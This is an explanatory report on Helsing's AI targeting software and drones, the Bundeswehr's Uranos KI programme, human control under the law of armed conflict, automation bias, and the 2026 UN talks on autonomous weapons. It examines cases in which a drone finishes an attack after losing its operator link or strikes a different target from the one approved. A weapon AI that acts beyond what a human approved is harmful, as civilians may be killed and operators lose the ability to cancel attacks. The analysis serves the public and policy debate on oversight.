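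Days earlier, German troops at Rudninkai had tried Helsing's targeting software for the first time. The software was Clarity, which Helsing had presented less than two weeks before. The Straits Times does not mention Altra or say whether the drone crews received anything that Clarity found. The German army has therefore tested a Helsing drone and Helsing targeting software at the same place in the same month, but there is still no public evidence that it has used Altra.

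### Uranos KI

The brigade in Lithuania is also due to receive Uranos KI, an AI reconnaissance network (KI is the German abbreviation for AI). It is meant to combine data from drones, satellites and radar stations into one picture of a large area. Hall explains in *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr* that NATO's eastern border is over 1,600 km long and would otherwise take an enormous number of people to watch.

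The Bundestag's budget committee approved Uranos KI on 3 December 2025 as one of eleven procurement projects worth over €2.5 billion in total, according to Mittler Report's *Mehr als 2,5 Milliarden Euro für elf Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2025). Earlier that year Hall had put its value at around €80 million. The Bundeswehr is buying eight complete systems from two manufacturers in parallel and wants them to use components already on the market. It expects a first usable version between 2026 and 2028, and other brigades will get the system after the one in Lithuania, as Fitzmaurice reported in *Germany approves procurement projects, plans AI reconnaissance system* (2025).

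The Bundeswehr's announcement did not name the two manufacturers. They are reportedly Airbus and Helsing, which had both bid for the project, as had Rheinmetall and the drone maker Quantum Systems. The plan was to test the two systems against each other until one won. This is a better way to compare targeting software than relying on the manufacturers' descriptions, because both systems have to find the same vehicles in the same terrain. The reports on the project give no results from 2026.

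They also don't name the software in Helsing's entry. Altra is plausible because it already combines drone feeds and other reports into a shared map. Clarity is also plausible, since it handles satellite data and German soldiers tested it at one of the brigade's bases. Helsing could also have combined parts of both. Uranos KI can't count as a sale of Altra unless the company or the Bundeswehr confirms that the entry uses it.

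Uranos KI covers only reconnaissance, not strike. Hall reports that the Bundeswehr later wants a second program to pass targets to drones and other units so they can attack sooner. That program would be very close to what Altra does, but it was not part of the Uranos tender. Under the plan, a human would still make every decision to attack.

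## Human control over AI-assisted targeting

Helsing promises that a human operator "stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions", according to Defence Industry Europe. This wording covers both drones that wait for the operator's approval before attacking (in the loop) and drones that attack unless the operator stops them (on the loop).

The word "critical" is just as vague. An attack through Altra involves at least five decisions: identifying an object as a tank, selecting it as a target, assigning a weapon, releasing that weapon, and aborting if something changes. As Helsing describes the system, software identifies the object and suggests the weapon. The operator selects the target, orders the launch and, with an HX-2, confirms the target when the drone arrives. Identification can be as critical as release, because if the software labels a school bus as a troop carrier and the operator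 believes it, the crucial mistake occurs before the weapon is released.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict is a better guide to which decisions matter. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Germany, Britain and Ukraine. Distinction requires soldiers to attack only military targets, never civilians who are taking no part in the fighting, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel the attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

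In the example of the tank at the edge of the wood, image recognition can help with distinction because it can tell a tank from a tractor. It can't settle proportionality, which depends on how much the tank matters that day and on who is in the farmhouse beside it. Assigning a weapon is a legal decision as well as a practical one, since a howitzer shell that lands 100 metres off may hit the farmhouse. The duty to cancel an attack lasts as long as anyone can still stop the weapon. All five decisions can therefore be critical, so an operator needs control over more than the launch.

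The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS, wrote in its *Rolling text* (2025) that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves a lot of room for argument about what is appropriate in a given context.

### When the link fails

The hardest case for human control is an HX-2 drone that loses its data link after the operator has approved the target. Defence Industry Europe reports that the drone can re-identify a target without a continuous connection, so it could still attack.

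There is a good case that the earlier approval is enough. The operator saw the tank, judged what was around it and decided to attack, and the drone is only carrying out that decision. Armies have always fired weapons that nobody can recall. The law permits howitzers, even though a shell in the air can't be diverted if an ambulance drives up. The HX-2 at least looks at the target again before it hits. Jamming strengthens the argument. If every drone aborted its attack when its link failed, a cheap jammer might protect a tank better than its armour does, and the attackers might go back to massed artillery, which is more dangerous for people living nearby.

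The argument against letting a drone finish an attack after it loses contact with its operator is that the scene may have changed since the operator approved the attack. The tank's crew may have surrendered, friendly soldiers may have captured the tank, or a family may have parked behind it. The drone could recognise the tank correctly and still fail to detect any of these changes. Nobody could carry out the duty to cancel the attack, because nobody could see the new scene or contact the drone.

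How much a lost link matters depends mostly on how long ago a human approved the strike. An HX-2 flying at 220 km/h covers two kilometres in 33 seconds, while a shell may spend a minute in the air, so a drone that loses its link two kilometres from the target is no worse than a howitzer. If the link fails 40 kilometres out, the drone flies on for another 11 minutes, much longer than a shell would. Requiring a human to confirm the target when the drone arrives would keep the time between approval and impact short. But a drone that loses its link on the way cannot receive that confirmation, so under this procedure it should abort.

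The drone might also attack a different tank from the one the operator approved, because it carries coordinates and a description, and the description may fit several vehicles. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN expert group, distinguished two cases on 4 September 2026. Soldiers can determine a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, or they can give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and let it determine which ones to attack. In the second case, the weapon still falls within the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon. An operator who approves one particular tank has selected the target, but if that tank drives off and the drone hits a similar one 300 metres away, the drone has selected it.

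In den Bosch also said that the description "lethal autonomous weapon" depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. An HX-2 that could pick its own target from a category might therefore qualify, even if its crews always confirm the choice.

Armies can write stricter rules than "in or on the loop". In its December 2025 draft, the GGE proposed that states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously, and ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself. For the HX-2, this could mean that an approval expires after 60 seconds without a link and the drone then dives into an empty field. This rule would be much easier to test on a range than Helsing's promise, but the army would lose some drones, at about €62,000 each, and some targets would escape.

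### Automation bias and the time to decide

Even with a perfect link, an operator has little control if they approve whatever the software proposes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 100 are military. A detector finds 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It produces 90 correct proposals and 90 wrong ones, because there are nine times as many non-military objects as military ones. If only ten of the 1,000 objects were military, the same detector would produce nine correct proposals and 99 wrong ones.

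The operator has to catch these mistakes. In the first case, an operator who rejects 80 percent of the wrong proposals still approves 18 attacks on the wrong objects, and one who rejects half of them approves 45. With a better detector that has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, only nine of 99 proposals would be wrong. But after a long run of correct proposals, the operator may stop checking carefully and approve the wrong ones too.

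Experiments suggest that people's trust in such advice varies with what they know about AI. In one by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so trained crews may behave differently. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that a short introduction to the software will make soldiers more sceptical of it.

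Time pressure makes careful checking harder. Howe reported that a spokesperson for Systematic, Helsing's partner, said its software can deliver a decision within three to six seconds, depending on the user. This figure is for Systematic's software, not Altra. It is unclear whether the time covers only the software's recommendation or also a person's approval, as "depending on the user" suggests.

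If the three to six seconds per proposal include the approval, an operator could get through the example's 180 proposals in nine to 18 minutes. At a minute each, they would take three hours. In six seconds a person can look at an image and a label, but can't call the nearest unit to ask whether its soldiers are in the wood. A quick approval may still be reasonable if headquarters staff have already spent an hour checking the target and its surroundings, so the approval time alone is little evidence of how carefully a target was checked.

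Military leaders have good reasons to want speed, because targets move and shoot back. General Sir Roly Walker said that Project ASGARD "exponentially reduces the time to see, decide, and strike", and Helsing's Gundbert Scherf spoke of networking forces "at the speed the threat situation demands" in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing and Systematic join forces to deliver sovereign European AI drone swarms*. But in a long-range drone strike, the flight takes most of the time. Taking a minute instead of six seconds to approve an HX-2 launch against a target 100 km away adds less than 4 percent to a flight of about 27 minutes at 220 km/h, so saving time is a poor reason to rush the first approval. Confirming the target on arrival is more urgent, though a loitering munition can circle while the operator looks, as long as its battery lasts and nobody shoots it down.

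### Clarity and the record of who decided

Helsing has described the human checks in Clarity, the platform it launched on 11 November 2026, in more detail than those in Altra. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that Clarity runs hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The agents look for military equipment and positions in sensor feeds, public sources, written reports and a unit's existing systems. Helsing trained Clarity's models on real operational data, synthetic data and simulations.

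According to Helsing, Clarity proposes a target only if independent sources support it, the software's confidence is high and an operator has confirmed it. The operator reviews the evidence and selects each target. Militarnyi's *Helsing Unveils Clarity AI-Powered Intelligence Analysis Platform* (2026) reports that sending a target to a weapon requires separate authorisation. Clarity records every decision with the name of the person who made it.

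The requirement for independent sources could help a great deal. Suppose that in the invented example above, Clarity proposed a target only if two detectors with the same error rates both flagged it. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 81 military objects and only nine others, so 10 percent of the proposals would be wrong instead of half. However, the system would miss 19 military objects instead of ten. If both detectors were trained on the same pictures, they might make the same mistakes, and the second would add little. Clarity's agents share one evidence base, so even if a hundred of them reach the same conclusion, they may all be relying on the same wrong report.

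There is no public evidence that Clarity passes the targets it finds to Altra, or that Altra keeps the same named record, so Clarity's safeguards are not evidence about Altra. Using Clarity to find targets and Altra to direct drones against them would be natural, and Helsing says that Clarity can connect to any manufacturer's weapons. Clarity's safeguards are also new, and at the launch Helsing did not disclose whether any military was already using the software or when it expected it to enter service.

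Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, points out that a named record would show who made a mistake but leaves open how much responsibility rests with the operator. The more the AI proposes, the heavier the burden on the person who confirms. If an operator has six seconds to judge a blurred image labelled "tank" and approves a strike on a tractor, the record would correctly name the operator. But it could also help everyone else avoid blame, including the officer who demanded six-second approvals and the company that trained the model.

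To improve control, records would need to show not only the operator's name but also what the operator saw, how long they looked, which proposals they rejected and which version of the software generated the proposals. If an operator had approved all 180 proposals they received, a commander could find out why before the next mission. The army could also slip known false targets into training and measure how many each crew catches. Without such checks, records would mainly be used to assign blame after the harm is done, although the prospect of blame may make some operators more careful.

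### What Germany, the Red Cross and critics want

Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control. That coalition has left office, but Germany has kept working on the question at the UN. In 2025 it submitted a working paper on the "human element" with ten other European countries, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Under the Bundeswehr's plan for the targeting program after Uranos KI, a person would also make every decision to attack.

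The coalition agreement rejected weapons that are "entirely" outside human control. An operator chooses when to launch an HX-2 and at what, so the drone does not fit that description even if it finishes the attack without a link. A government could reject fully autonomous weapons in these terms and still buy nearly everything Helsing sells. Höller notes that some arms control researchers worry about autonomous targeting in loitering munitions in particular.

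In a working paper for the UN talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would limit other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", meaning objects such as tanks that are military regardless of how they are being used. A farmhouse would be excluded because it becomes a military objective only through its use, for example if soldiers fire from it. This limit would matter for the HX-2, which carries munitions against structures as well as tanks. If the drone attacked autonomously after losing its link, the rule would allow it to strike a tank but not the farmhouse.

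Some states want to go further. Reaching Critical Will reported that, at one meeting of the expert group, a delegation called for a ban on weapons that are unpredictable or don't allow meaningful human control. The effect of such a ban would depend largely on how "meaningful" is defined. A minimum time to review each target, or a time limit on each approval, would be easier to enforce.

Supporters of these weapons answer that precision protects civilians. This has some merit, since a drone that can see its target should scatter less than artillery. Russia similarly told the UN that autonomous weapons have big advantages for compliance with the law. But precision only means hitting what you aim at, so a precise drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank will hit the tractor.

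### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible agreement. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called this a positive signal at a time of growing polarisation.

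The agreement left out provisions that some countries wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France listed other gaps, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. These points are among the most important for a drone that has lost its communications link.

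The states also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgement don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to decide for itself what form human control takes, and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Under these readings, an HX-2 could attack without a link to its operator and still count as being under human control.

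The review conference in November was to consider whether to turn the elements into a treaty. By August over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban. The Red Cross wanted states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations.

UN talks on "killer robots" ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The final text leaves open whether any future rules will be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in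 *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could focus on what it lacks. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The mandate does more than extend the talks, because states now have an agreed text and a deadline. But any state can still block the result in 2028, and the German brigade in Lithuania is due to start receiving its strike drones in 2027. Existing law will apply to those drones from the first day, but the Bundeswehr will have to decide for itself how long an operator's approval lasts after the link to the drone is lost.
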